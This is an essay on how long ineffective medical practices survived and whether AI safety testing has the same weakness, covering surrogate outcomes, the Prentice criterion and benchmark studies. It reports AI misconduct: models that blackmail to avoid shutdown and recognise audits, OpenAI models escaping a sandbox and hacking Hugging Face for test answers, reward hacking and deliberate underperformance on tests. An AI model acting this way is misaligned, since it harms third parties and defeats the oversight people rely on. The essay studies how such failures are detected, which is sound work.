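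*Drugs to correct heart rhythm abnormalities in patients having a heart attack*, a page from *Testing Treatments* (a book on fair tests in medicine), attributes the failure to report some of the lethal trials to commercial motives and refers readers to the lorcainide paper. In Hampton's less sinister account, editors were not interested, and then the investigators lost interest too.

The cardiologist John Mandrola, writing in Sensible Medicine's *Publication Bias and Therapeutic Fashion*, is not sure an earlier paper would have changed anything, because readers could have dismissed the deaths as chance, just as the investigators did. But the result might have mattered when combined with others. In 1988, reviewers pooled 14 trials of lidocaine, an older rhythm drug. The odds of early death were about a third higher with the drug, but the margin of error ran from a 2% reduction to a 95% increase,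 so the result just missed statistical significance. A rough recalculation that adds the lorcainide deaths moves the range to between a 4% and a 105% increase, which is statistically significant. The reviewers might have left out a trial of a different drug, and statistical significance would not have made the result certain, but the combined result would have been harder to ignore.

According to Testing Treatments, the first systematic review of the rhythm drugs, in 1983, found no evidence that they reduced deaths, but doctors kept prescribing them.

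Missing trials can distort the evidence even for drugs that have been tested many times. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (2008) compared the FDA's trial results with those published in journals. By the FDA's analysis, 51% of the trials were positive. The drugs looked 32% more effective in the journals than in the agency's files, and the gap ranged from 11% to 69% for individual drugs. The researchers could not tell whether companies and investigators had failed to submit the unwelcome results or journals had rejected them, though both played a part in the lorcainide case.

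### What the national death rate did not reveal

In *Deadly Medicine*, the writer Thomas Moore claimed that heart rhythm drugs had killed more than 50,000 Americans in the two years when CAST was enrolling patients. Anderson, Pratt and colleagues (1997) tested that claim in *Impact of the Food and Drug Administration Approval of Flecainide and Encainide*. They fitted a straight line to the yearly death rate from coronary disease from 1982 to 1991, then looked for departures from it as sales of the new drugs rose and fell.

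The researchers found no increase in the death rate. It was 126 per 100,000 people in 1985, before flecainide went on sale. It fell to 114 in 1987 and 110 in 1988, when sales peaked, and to 103 in 1990, after CAST. The researchers said that the data easily ruled out an extra 6,000 to 25,000 deaths a year and that they could not confirm Moore's allegation.

This is a serious challenge to the largest estimates for the two new drugs. If all 200,000 people taking them had faced the same extra risk as CAST's patients, the toll would have been:

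200,000 × 4.8% ≈ 9,600 deaths in ten months, or about 11,500 a year

That figure falls within the range that Anderson and colleagues ruled out. One likely reason for the difference is that many people who took the drugs were not like CAST's patients. Maloney wrote that the drugs had become extremely popular for treating harmless extra heartbeats and rhythm problems that start in the heart's upper chambers.

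The analysis is much weaker evidence about rhythm drugs as a whole. Encainide and flecainide belonged to a broader family, the class I drugs, and did not expand the market for it. The family's total sales were falling by 3% to 4% a year before CAST and fell by 12% in the year after it. If the older drugs in the family were just as dangerous, patients had been dying from them all along, and the straight line already included those deaths. If the whole family was killing 25,000 people a year, a 12% drop in sales would have prevented about 3,000 deaths, half the smallest change that Anderson and colleagues considered.

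Whatever the drugs' true toll, national figures did not show the harm that CAST found among 1,498 patients. Coronary deaths fell every year while the new drugs were most popular, so anyone who looked at the figures in 1988 could easily have given the drugs some of the credit.

### When a control group seems cruel

A doctor who is sure a treatment saves lives will see the control group as patients left to die. When CAST began, ethicists argued about whether it was acceptable to give half the patients a placebo. But this objection depends on how confident people are in the treatment, and they can be very confident without evidence from a trial.

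In the late 1980s, doctors began treating breast cancer with doses of chemotherapy high enough to destroy a patient's bone marrow, so they removed some of the marrow beforehand and returned it afterwards. Testing Treatments' *Bone marrow transplantation* places the treatment in a long tradition of assuming that more is better. Ordinary chemotherapy kills some cancer cells, so a much larger dose should kill more, perhaps all. The National Cancer Institute's *High-Dose Chemotherapy for Breast Cancer* (2001) says that researchers ran very few randomised trials of the treatment before the mid-1990s.

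Investigators who did attempt such trials struggled to find volunteers. They expected to enrol about 1,000 women in two studies within three years, but it took seven, according to Testing Treatments (2016). A woman who joined had to sign a form that spelled out her poor prognosis and said there was no evidence that transplants were better than standard treatment. Outside the trials, an enthusiastic doctor could tell her that a transplant might save her life, and she could be certain of getting one.

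The trials eventually showed no benefit over standard chemotherapy. By then some 30,000 women had undergone the treatment, according to *The breast cancer HDCT/transplant debacle* in Oncology NEWS International. If those treatments were spread evenly over about ten years, doctors treated about 3,000 women a year. If the treatment had been available only in trials and the same women had agreed to take part, the two studies could have enrolled everyone they needed in about four months.

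### Whether a duty to prove efficacy shortens the delay

The 1962 law covers drugs, but no equivalent rule covers new operations. If the lack of a rule were the main cause of delay, we would expect many operations but few drugs to fail after becoming routine.

The counts of reversals do not fit that expectation well. Drugs made up 129 of the 396 reversals (33%) that Herrera-Perez and colleagues collected, while procedures made up 81 (20%) and devices 35 (9%). The 64 reversals in the cancer survey by Haslam and colleagues included 28 drugs and 9 procedures. But neither survey shows how often each kind of practice failed when researchers tested it. Drugs may top both lists because researchers test them more often, and a placebo pill is much easier to arrange than a sham operation. The counts do show that many drugs fail despite the rule.

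Flecainide had been on sale for about three years when CAST stopped it. In 2016, after a small randomised trial, the FDA gave early approval to olaratumab, a drug for sarcoma (a group of cancers that includes tumours of muscle and fat). Thousands of patients received it before a larger trial showed, also after three years, that it did not prolong survival. Both delays were short compared with the two decades in which doctors suppressed extra beats with one drug or another.

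The law deserves only part of the credit for that. A public institute paid for CAST, whose pilot study began before either drug was on the market. Haslam and colleagues also note that companies often delay or never complete the follow-up trials required after an early approval.

The law also leaves a large gap, because it applies to products and the FDA does not regulate how doctors practise. Once a drug is on sale, a doctor may prescribe it at a dose or for a purpose that nobody has tested. Nobody had to approve the theory that extra heartbeats should be suppressed, and high-dose chemotherapy seems to have spread in much the same way.

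A payment rule worked better in at least one case. *Evidence-based de-implementation for contradicted, unproven, and aspiring healthcare practices* (Prasad and Ioannidis, 2014) describes a stent, a small tube that holds open a narrowed artery, designed for use in the brain. The FDA allowed it onto the market in 2005 based on one study without a control group, which suggested that it widened the artery. The next year Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, announced that it would pay for the procedure only within a randomised trial, and it kept that rule when the manufacturer pressed it to change. Only a few hundred Americans had received the device by 2011, when the trial showed that 14.7% of patients with stents had a stroke or died within 30 days, compared with 5.8% of those on medical treatment alone.

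The lack of a rule probably prolongs the delay for surgery, but a rule can also fail. Medicare's condition worked because it required evidence about strokes and deaths, and did so before the procedure had spread. The FDA accepted heart recordings as evidence for encainide and flecainide, and approval on those terms may have reassured doctors who would otherwise have been more cautious.

Most medical practices have undergone neither kind of test. Prasad and Ioannidis cite an assessment of systematic reviews in which the evidence could neither support nor refute 49% of the treatments. They also report that 48% of the American College of Cardiology's recommendations rested on expert opinion alone. Many of those practices may well be effective.

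### Who pays to find out

The people best placed to test a practice are often those who provide it, and they have the most to lose from a bad result. Testing Treatments calls the marrow transplant programmes a "cash cow" for cancer services. The doctors who offered transplants could have sincerely believed in the treatment while being paid for it, and nothing in their daily work required them to check whether they were right.

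Public bodies and charities have done most of the work of overturning established practices. Herrera-Perez and colleagues recorded who paid for each of the 396 trials:

| Source of funding | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Non-industry only | 253 | 63.9% |
| Industry and non-industry together | 88 | 22.2% |
| Industry only | 36 | 9.1% |
| Non-industry with an insurer or development bank | 3 | 0.8% |
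| Not found | 16 | 4.0% |

These shares are low compared with industry's share of trials in general, at least in cancer research. Haslam and colleagues found that industry had fully or partly funded 41% of the trials that overturned a cancer practice, compared with 78% of randomised cancer trials in general.

Companies may prefer to test new products, which they need trials to sell, over old ones that already sell. That would produce the same gap without anyone suppressing a result, but it would still leave the testing of established practices to funders with less money and no direct stake in them. Targeted cancer drugs are an exception. Industry paid for nine of the eleven trials that overturned one, and Haslam and colleagues suggest that these drugs cost too much for anyone else to test.

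### After the trial

CAST very quickly changed what doctors prescribed. Sales of encainide, flecainide and similar drugs fell by 75%, according to Anderson and colleagues. Doctors were slower to give up older class I drugs that CAST had not tested. *Doctors are prescribing fewer and safer antiarrhythmic drugs than in the 1980s*, from the US health research agency AHRQ, describes a gradual move from those drugs to others that are less risky after a heart attack.

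Doctors have returned to other practices after an unfavourable trial. In 2007 a large trial called COURAGE found that people with narrowed heart arteries and stable chest pain did no better if they routinely received a procedure to open the artery, usually with a stent, than if they started with the best available medical treatment. Prasad and Ioannidis report that the number of these procedures in the United States fell by 13% in the following month but was back to its earlier level by 2010.

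Advocates of stents objected that COURAGE was too small, that its patients were unrepresentative, and that some had switched treatments. A second trial, FAME 2, used a blood-flow test to select patients and found that stents reduced the need for later procedures, but it found no difference in heart deaths, heart attacks or strokes. Prasad and Ioannidis calculate that doctors placed ten stents to avoid one later procedure in FAME 2 and twelve in COURAGE, so the results of the supposedly contradictory trials were similar.

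They see this as a common pattern, in which supporters of a discredited practice defend it using easier outcomes, favourable subgroups or weak comparisons. They propose that any study meant to revive a practice should use outcomes and controls at least as rigorous as those in the trial that contradicted it. Prasad also worked on both surveys of reversals and is a committed critic of low-value medicine. They warn in the paper that their opinions may be biased, and they concede that some patients may benefit from a treatment that fails on average. The proposed standard seems fair to both sides, because a study that met it could still show a real benefit in a subgroup.

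Supporters can also demand proof of harm before they give up a practice. Hospital staff often wear gowns and gloves around patients who carry drug-resistant bacteria, a precaution based on before-and-after comparisons. Two randomised trials failed to find a benefit, but hospitals carried on, and some experts argued that hospitals should stop only if the precaution proved harmful. This demand may help explain why doctors dropped encainide and flecainide so much faster than stents, though two cases cannot settle the matter. CAST found extra deaths and made the front page of the *New York Times*, whereas COURAGE found only that patients could safely have started with a simpler treatment.

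Researchers know little about how to get rid of a practice that has failed. Niven and colleagues reviewed 109 publications on the subject and found 43 different terms for it, which makes earlier work harder to search for. Doctors were most likely to abandon a practice when someone actively tried to change what they did. But only one of the 109 publications was a randomised trial, so the evidence for this finding is weaker than the evidence against many of the practices. Only two of the publications discussed how to stop an abandoned practice from coming back.

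### The features that caused delay

1. **Surrogate outcomes:** regulators and doctors accepted an easy measurement as proof of the benefit that mattered.
2. **A persuasive theory:** people were so sure of the treatment that a control group seemed unethical.
3. **Small numbers:** neither one doctor's patients nor a small trial could reliably reveal a difference in deaths.
4. **Unpublished results:** journals rejected unwelcome or unfashionable findings, or investigators and companies dropped them.
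5. **No requirement to prove efficacy:** nobody had to show that the practice improved the outcome that mattered before its use spread.
6. **Interested judges:** the people who decided whether the practice worked also delivered it and earned money from it.
7. **Use after contradiction:** doctors continued with the practice, or returned to it, after a good trial had found no benefit.

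## Three arguments that AI safety is not like medicine

Several conditions that delayed the discovery of ineffective treatments in medicine have counterparts in AI safety. Developers judge their safety practices largely by test scores, which are surrogate outcomes, and they run many of the tests themselves, on products they sell. The harms that matter most are rare. Medicine had trained researchers, regulators and deaths that could be counted, yet Herrera-Perez and colleagues still found 396 medical reversals. If doctors could be wrong that often about treatments they used every day, AI developers are probably wrong about some of their safeguards. This analogy is a reason to check whether safety practices work, but it cannot identify any that fail. Three objections would weaken that reason if they hold.

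### Failures would show

An AI developer can come much closer than a doctor to seeing the same case with and without a practice. It can copy a model exactly, apply a safety practice to only one copy, and put the same thousand requests to both in an afternoon. Outsiders also compete to break new models, and one public effort collected 60,000 successful attacks. Serious incidents reach the news. People should therefore notice a useless practice in weeks rather than decades.

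Nobody seems to have published this as a reply to the medical comparison, but Jan Leike, who researches alignment (getting models to behave as their developers intend) at Anthropic, comes close. *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) describes how Anthropic audits its models automatically. One model sets up a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to make the model under test misbehave, and another model judges the result. Early in 2025, Leike was worried enough about models that lied and cheated to write an internal memo. By November, audit scores had improved greatly, and some fairly simple extra training had nearly eliminated one kind of misbehaviour, which includes blackmailing people to avoid a shutdown.

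An effective practice should produce a fall like that, but so would a model that had learned to recognise the audit. Anthropic found and removed some training data that had made Claude Opus 4.5 suspicious of tests, and the finished model was less suspicious and better behaved. Leike concludes from this that evaluation awareness explains only a small part of the progress. But he calls the audits very imperfect, and says researchers are still working in "easy mode" because they can read and understand what their models do.

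*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) makes a more limited case for testing. It argues that safety evaluations are informative and that people should ask which claims a given test can establish. If a model's true rate of harmful answers were 1%, a test of 520 prompts would have a more than 99% chance of producing at least one. A test that produces none is therefore strong evidence against a rate that high, but almost no evidence against a rate of one in 100,000.

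#### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. The models got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) give most of the dates:

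| Date | What people noticed |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and on-call staff decided that the test could continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI opened a security incident after an outage, but the people in charge did not know about the message board, and testing soon resumed |
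| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked, apparently by an AI agent, and did not know whose |
| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected the activity to the attack on Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its involvement |

The alarm came about eight weeks after the first sighting and eight days after the models began running code on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. Hugging Face had already found and contained the attack when OpenAI got in touch, according to *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026).

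Eight weeks is much shorter than the two decades doctors spent suppressing extra heartbeats, and OpenAI published a detailed account of the failure. But the victim, Hugging Face, had its own security staff and was in a position to raise the alarm. If a model gives a stranger useful advice about making a poison, nobody is in that position. Axios reports that in the following weeks Anthropic and Meta said their models had also hacked real systems during testing, so such failures may not always come to light promptly.

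OpenAI's follow-up work is better evidence that AI is easy to test. The evaluation had run without many of the safeguards on the company's public products. Afterwards, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks the systems around it, and found that the rate of attacks could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had ChatGPT's usual instructions and supporting software. Cardiologists could never have made such a comparison in a few weeks. OpenAI also found that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in if it had been running. But OpenAI designed the test and improved its monitors after it knew what had gone wrong, so neither result shows how well the safeguards would handle a failure that nobody has seen yet.

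#### Counting injuries instead of test scores

The robotaxi company Waymo counts real injuries. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities, and by June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver:

Human benchmark: 3.77 injury crashes per million miles × 271.3 ≈ 1,023

Waymo: 0.67 injury crashes per million miles × 271.3 ≈ 182

Difference: 1,023 − 182 = 841 fewer, or 82%

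This is the company's own analysis, and nobody randomly assigned journeys to Waymo's cars and human drivers. Waymo adjusts the human rate for the parts of each city where its cars drive, and for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that people never report to the police. Without the second adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's cars would still have 74% fewer injury crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund, made its own comparison over about 50 million earlier miles and found 81% fewer injury crashes (*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026).

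Waymo's cars can be compared with human drivers because injury crashes leave records and Waymo publishes its mileage. IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for any other company because the others do not publish their mileage. IIHS's president said the present data system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously. Harm from chatbots is much harder to measure, since people who commit crimes with a model's help have good reason to hide it. Waymo's figures also compare a whole car with a human driver, so we cannot tell from them which of the company's safety practices account for the difference.

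Researchers rarely attempt anything similar for other kinds of AI. *Whose Safety?* (2026) classified 2,182 AI safety papers from 2020 to 2025. Almost 94% relied on automated measurements, and only about 17 (0.8%) drew on systems in use. Companies may count more harm internally than researchers publish.

#### When trial and error fails

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2022) gives a general reason to expect that some failures will stay hidden. He accepts that engineers usually succeed by trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it, but argues that this fails when they cannot see what goes wrong. He imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers soon write programs that fail without producing a message, so the dashboard looks better without any benefit to customers.

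Wentworth thinks training a model on human ratings has the same effect. It fixes some problems, but it also rewards any answer whose faults the raters overlook, so the remaining problems become harder to see. This can happen without anyone intending it, even with a model too simple to deceive deliberately. Other problems stay hidden because they take a long time to appear. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and a laboratory test would not have revealed the damage it did to people over decades.

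OpenAI's investigation found something like the executive's mistake. Some models had earned high scores in training by getting around the rules of a task, and this cheating became more common during one training run. OpenAI found the increase when it later reviewed the models' reasoning. The episode supports Wentworth's claim that rewards can encourage hidden faults, but in this case the faults left evidence that OpenAI could find.

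Max Harms (2025), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, disputes how far the argument goes. He considers how to turn a powerful AI that mostly accepts correction into one that always does, a harder problem than any current safeguard has to solve. He guesses that trial and error has about an 11% chance of solving it, but denies that anyone can know in advance that it will fail. Tests can still provide some evidence, just as each harder algebra test a student passes is some evidence of understanding, even though the teacher cannot see inside the student's mind.

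Wentworth replied that people who substitute an easy measurement for a difficult one are usually not measuring what they think they are. He acknowledged that some fields avoid the problem because enough customers can recognise a bad product. It seems useful to sort AI failures the same way, by whether users can recognise them. Users notice when a chatbot insults them or refuses a harmless request, so a practice meant to prevent those things could not fail unnoticed for long. A practice meant to stop chatbots from helping people build weapons could, because users have no way to notice that a chatbot would help someone else build one.

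### Trials are the wrong standard

Even if some failures can stay hidden, it does not follow that developers should use controlled trials to find them. Several authors have made parts of this argument, but none seems to have made the full argument against the comparison with medicine.

Some of the outcomes that developers most want to prevent must not happen even once, so no trial can count them. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warns that too high a standard of evidence leads people to neglect dangers without precedent. It cites the space shuttle Challenger, whose nine successful missions before the 1986 disaster contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings. Those missions were weaker evidence of safety than they must have seemed, because a shuttle with a one-in-ten chance of disaster on each flight would still complete nine in a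 row 39% of the time.

Trials can also take longer than a model stays in use. CAST took about two years from its first patient to its first results. In the six months that Leike describes, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) says that randomised trials can provide strong evidence about an AI system even if nobody can fully explain how it works, but only for the combination of model, people and working methods that was tested. Trials of common harms could be faster, since a chatbot with millions of users could supply enough conversations in days.

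Developers also use several layers of protection together, which can hide the effect of each one. Suppose that 1,000 people ask a chatbot for help with a crime. Safety training makes the model refuse 900 of them, and a filter would block the same 900. The other 100 requests succeed, and the number stays at 100 if investigators remove either layer alone. Each layer therefore looks useless, but all 1,000 requests would succeed if both were removed. Investigators could detect this by adding a group with neither layer, but few developers would allow that outside a laboratory.

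#### Proof as a way to delay

Companies can also demand proof to delay rules they dislike. S. J. Green, who headed research at British American Tobacco while it was concealing evidence about smoking, later called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay" (quoted in Hiscott 2025, *Smokescreen*). Casper and colleagues print a 2024 statement against an AI bill beside 1965 testimony on tobacco and a 1990 paper opposing action on climate change, with the subjects blacked out, and invite readers to guess which is which. They add that people who call for evidence-based AI policy are a varied group, and similar wording does not prove that any of them is stalling.

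This history is a good reason to require safeguards before anyone has proved that AI will cause a disaster, but a much weaker reason to leave them untested once in use, because a company can also profit from keeping a cheap practice that does nothing. Hiscott and Casper and colleagues do not oppose testing, and they want rules that would make companies produce more evidence, for example by documenting risks and reporting what they do about them.

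#### The parachute argument

Doctors who consider a trial unnecessary sometimes compare their treatment to a parachute. In a satirical paper, *Parachute use to prevent death and major trauma related to gravitational challenge*, Smith and Pell (2003) reported searching for randomised trials of parachutes and finding none. They suggested that the most radical supporters of evidence-based medicine should organise one and take part.

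The joke has a sound point. Almost everyone who falls from an aircraft without a parachute dies, so a trial of parachutes would not need a control group. The effect of the cancer drug dostarlimab may be almost as clear. *A novel trial methodology to test interventions with very large effect sizes* reported that the cancer had not returned in any of the first 12 patients, none of whom had undergone the usual surgery or chemoradiotherapy.

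In 2018, researchers published a second joke about parachutes, a randomised trial that found no significant benefit from using them. They had been able to recruit only people in small aircraft parked on the ground. Their serious point, quoted in ENTtoday (2019), was that when people already believe in a practice, a trial may selectively enrol those at lower risk. A trial of an AI safeguard could have the same flaw if developers let investigators remove the safeguard only where little could go wrong.

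Few medical practices deserve the comparison with parachutes. Researchers went through 822 articles that cited Smith and Pell and found 35 that likened a specific practice to a parachute. For 22 of these practices, they found at least one randomised trial, though not every trial had finished:

| Result | Practices |
|---|---|
| Significant benefit | 6 |
| No benefit, or net harm | 5 |
| Mixed | 5 |
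| Trial halted | 2 |
| Trial still under way | 4 |

Only six of the 16 practices with results had clear support. The researchers could calculate the size of the benefit for five of those six, and it ranged from 11 to 31 fewer bad outcomes per 100 patients. That is excellent for a medical treatment but far less than a parachute achieves. Some of the 13 practices without a trial, which included mechanical ventilation for acute lung injury, may be as effective as their supporters believe, so six in 16 is not a success rate for all such claims. Still, a doctor's certainty that a trial would be pointless was a poor guide to what the trial found.

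Cutting a test environment off from the internet might have seemed as obviously effective as a parachute, but in July OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated environment that the company had tested and validated. Developers also do not know what would happen without most AI safeguards, whereas the result of falling from an aircraft without a parachute is well known. For example, nobody knows how many people would carry out an attack if they had the help of an unprotected model.

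### Critics have already noticed

The worry that AI safety practices could fail "without anyone noticing" may also be out of date, because many people already say openly that the practices are inadequate. Doctors largely trusted the treatments that later proved ineffective, but there is no comparable consensus that AI safety practices work.

One of the most detailed criticisms comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, in a series whose authors speak only for themselves. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (Collman, Rogero and Brewer, 2025) reviews the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and compares AI development to walking through a minefield. Most of the frameworks tried to avoid the mines that developers could already detect, and some companies were working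 on better detectors, but the frameworks made almost no allowance for mines that nobody could detect yet.

None of the five documents stated how much risk the company would accept after applying its safeguards, or how it would estimate that risk. NASA often publishes its estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure and the level at which it would stop. Collman and colleagues also object that several companies treat a test as if it revealed everything a model can do. A model that fails a test of dangerous skills may do better with further training, or may have deliberately underperformed. They reprint the companies' sentences, adding the missing uncertainty in braces. For example, they insert "we assess to" before "pose" in Google DeepMind's reference to models that "pose risks of severe harm".

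Some people inside the companies are nearly as frank. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* was first written for Anthropic's staff and later adapted for the public. It does, however, describe most current language models as "pretty well aligned". Leike also admits in his title that alignment is unsolved.

But medicine had critics too, and a warning that a practice might fail is much easier to ignore than a count of deaths. Despite Lown's warning and the unfavourable 1983 review, doctors kept prescribing heart rhythm drugs until CAST compared deaths among treated patients with deaths in a control group.

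A practice can also be inadequate without being ineffective. A filter that blocks 99 of every 100 dangerous requests has a large effect, but it is not enough if one success could kill thousands of people and attackers can keep trying. Collman and colleagues judged the frameworks by comparing their text with the standards of older industries, and did not measure the effect of any safeguard. Even if all their criticisms are correct, a developer could not use them to decide which practices to keep. The documents they reviewed date from December 2023 to March 2025, and companies have since revised some of them.

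No published author seems to have argued that open criticism makes the medical comparison irrelevant, and Collman and colleagues would probably not support that argument. They criticize the frameworks for leaving out scenarios in which safeguards fail without anyone noticing. They also argue that competition discourages companies from honestly estimating total risk. This is an inference from the companies' incentives, but it resembles what happened in medicine, where the people who judged a treatment often earned money from it.

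### Where the views divide

Quick tests are useful only if their scores track harm. If a model that refuses more requests in a test also does less damage in the world, developers can learn in an afternoon what took cardiologists years. If the two are unrelated, running more tests won't help, just as more heart recordings could confirm that the extra beats had gone but not that patients were safer.

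The three objections also imply different results from controlled comparisons. If failures would be visible, developers should already have found and dropped the useless practices. Few results should be surprising if the critics have already noticed every problem. Researchers have run these comparisons for some practices, so we can check both predictions.

People also disagree about who could detect a failure. Hugging Face noticed a break-in on its own servers, but an outsider checking whether a filter prevents crimes would need access to the system and some way to learn what users did next. The developer has access to the system but also has an interest in finding that the filter works.

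The remaining disagreement is about whether trials are feasible. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out standards for trials of how AI systems affect human performance, so some researchers think randomisation can answer questions about AI. Those trials can measure the performance of every participant, whereas a trial of a safeguard against a rare harm may need millions of conversations before a single case occurs in the control group.

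## Whether safety test scores track real harm

AI developers usually judge a safety practice by a test score, which is a surrogate for the harm they want to prevent. Medical statisticians have defined a formal condition for when a surrogate can replace the true outcome, and it also applies to safety tests.

### The Prentice criterion

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict condition for replacing a true outcome with a surrogate. Once we know a patient's result on the surrogate, learning which treatment the patient received should tell us nothing more about the true outcome:

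P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

The left side is the chance of the outcome among patients with a given surrogate result who received a given treatment. The right side is the chance among all patients with that result. When the two are equal, the treatment affects the outcome only in ways that the surrogate captures. Prentice also required that the surrogate predict the outcome.

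Extra heartbeats did predict deaths among heart-attack survivors, but CAST showed that they failed the main condition. In that trial, 8.3% of patients on encainide or flecainide died, against 3.5% on placebo. Suppose that the drugs removed the extra beats in 90% of the patients who took them, and that the beats went away without treatment in 10% of the others. If a patient's risk depended only on heart rhythm, the death rates would have to satisfy two equations:

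0.9 × (rate with corrected rhythm) + 0.1 × (rate with extra beats) = 8.3%

0.1 × (rate with corrected rhythm) + 0.9 × (rate with extra beats) = 3.5%

Solving for the risk of death gives 8.9% with a corrected rhythm and 2.9% with extra beats. A corrected rhythm would have to triple the risk, the opposite of what doctors had seen in untreated patients. The drugs must therefore have harmed people in some way that the recordings did not capture, so two patients with identical recordings faced different risks if only one was taking the drug.

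The criterion is hard to verify because doing so requires trials that measure both the surrogate and the true outcome, and investigators usually want a surrogate so they can avoid such trials. A trial may also be too small to detect a remaining effect of the treatment. Regulators still accept some surrogates on imperfect evidence. For example, they approve drugs based on their ability to lower blood pressure, because trials of many different drugs have linked lower blood pressure to fewer strokes.

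### What a safety benchmark would have to do

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with rules for scoring the responses. Suppose two versions of a chatbot each refuse 98% of the dangerous requests on a benchmark. The developer trained version A on requests very similar to those in the benchmark, and version B on a much wider range. When people use them, A gives 30 harmful answers per million conversations and B gives 10. The scores are equal, but anyone who knows how the developer trained each version can guess which does more harm, so the benchmark fails Prentice's condition.

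To show that a benchmark score reflects a safety practice's full effect on harm, a developer would need to score many versions of a model, some with the practice and some without, and count the harms each one caused in use. If the score does reflect the full effect, versions with similar scores should cause similar amounts of harm whether or not they have the practice. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for an AI safety practice.

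A benchmark could also be a good proxy for one practice's effect on real harm and a poor proxy for another's. A filter that blocks harmful answers leaves the model unchanged, so a test of the model alone would show no benefit even if the filter prevented most of the harm. Training the model on the benchmark's own questions would raise its score with little or no effect on harm.

### Scores that rise with general ability

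A safety score can also go up when nobody has tried to make a model safer. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked for benchmarks with this problem. They compared many models' results on ordinary tests of ability and found the single pattern that accounted for most of the differences between models. They used each model's score on that pattern as a measure of its general capability. This measure explained most of the variation in scores on many safety benchmarks.

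A company can expect a better score on such a benchmark just by training a bigger model. If it also changed its safety training, it cannot tell from the score whether the new training helped. This is the before-and-after problem again, because the score might have risen without the new training, just as an illness might have passed without treatment.

These benchmarks may still be useful despite the correlation. A model that knows more medicine may give fewer dangerous answers to worried patients, and a test that detects this improvement is working properly. The correlation is a bigger problem for deliberate misuse, where a more capable model could get a better safety score while also helping criminals do more harm.

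Ren and colleagues recommended that safety researchers prioritize measures that do not closely follow model size. Their analysis covers models that developers have since replaced, so it is a poor guide to which of today's benchmarks have this problem. Later studies have tested benchmarks more directly by changing the test conditions or comparing the test with real use.

### The same model in different software

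Most safety benchmarks send a question straight to a model and score the reply. Products often place the model inside other software, called a scaffold, which may give it tools, have it check its work or divide a job into parts. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measured how much a scaffold changes the score when the model and the questions stay the same.

He tested six models in four setups:

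- **Direct:** the model received the question and answered it.
- **Reasoning loop:** the model could reason in steps and use a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad before answering.
- **Critic:** a second copy of the model reviewed the first answer for unsafe, biased or false content, and the first copy could then revise it once.
- **Split task:** the model broke the question into smaller ones, answered each separately, and combined the results.

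The questions came from four benchmarks. One measures social bias, another measures whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and a third measures sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The last checks whether a model refuses dangerous requests without also refusing harmless ones. Together they contain 2,617 questions:

6 models × 4 setups × 2,617 questions = 62,808 responses

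Gringras analysed 60,112 of these and excluded the other 2,696, mostly because the wrong version of one model had answered 2,000 of the sycophancy questions.

The study borrowed several protections from clinical trials. Gringras registered his hypotheses and main analysis in advance and published a list of his later departures from the plan. The largest was a change to the sycophancy test, which he made after finding that the registered questions did not measure sycophancy. A fixed procedure scored about 81% of the responses by matching multiple-choice answers to a key. Another AI model judged the rest, after software had removed signs of which model and setup had produced them. Gringras also decided in advance to treat differences of up to two percentage points as negligible, so that he could distinguish evidence that a scaffold was harmless from an inconclusive result.

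Averaged over all the models and benchmarks, 75.9% of direct answers were safe. The figure was 75.1% with the reasoning loop and 75.0% with the critic, both close enough to count as equivalent. It fell to 68.6% when the software split the task, which is about one more unsafe answer for every 14 questions. The averages concealed much larger differences between models:

| Model | Safe answers, direct | Change with reasoning loop | Change with critic | Change with split task |
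|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| Llama 4 | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |

Changes are in percentage points. Gemini's figures leave out sycophancy, the benchmark on which models scored lowest, so its level is not comparable with the others.

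A buyer who saw only the direct answers would think Opus much safer than Llama, because it scored 18 points higher. When the task was split, the gap was less than two points. On the sycophancy questions alone, splitting the task lowered Opus's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama's by 18.8. The average change on that benchmark was close to zero, so reporting only the average would have suggested that splitting the task made no difference.

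#### How much of the fall was real

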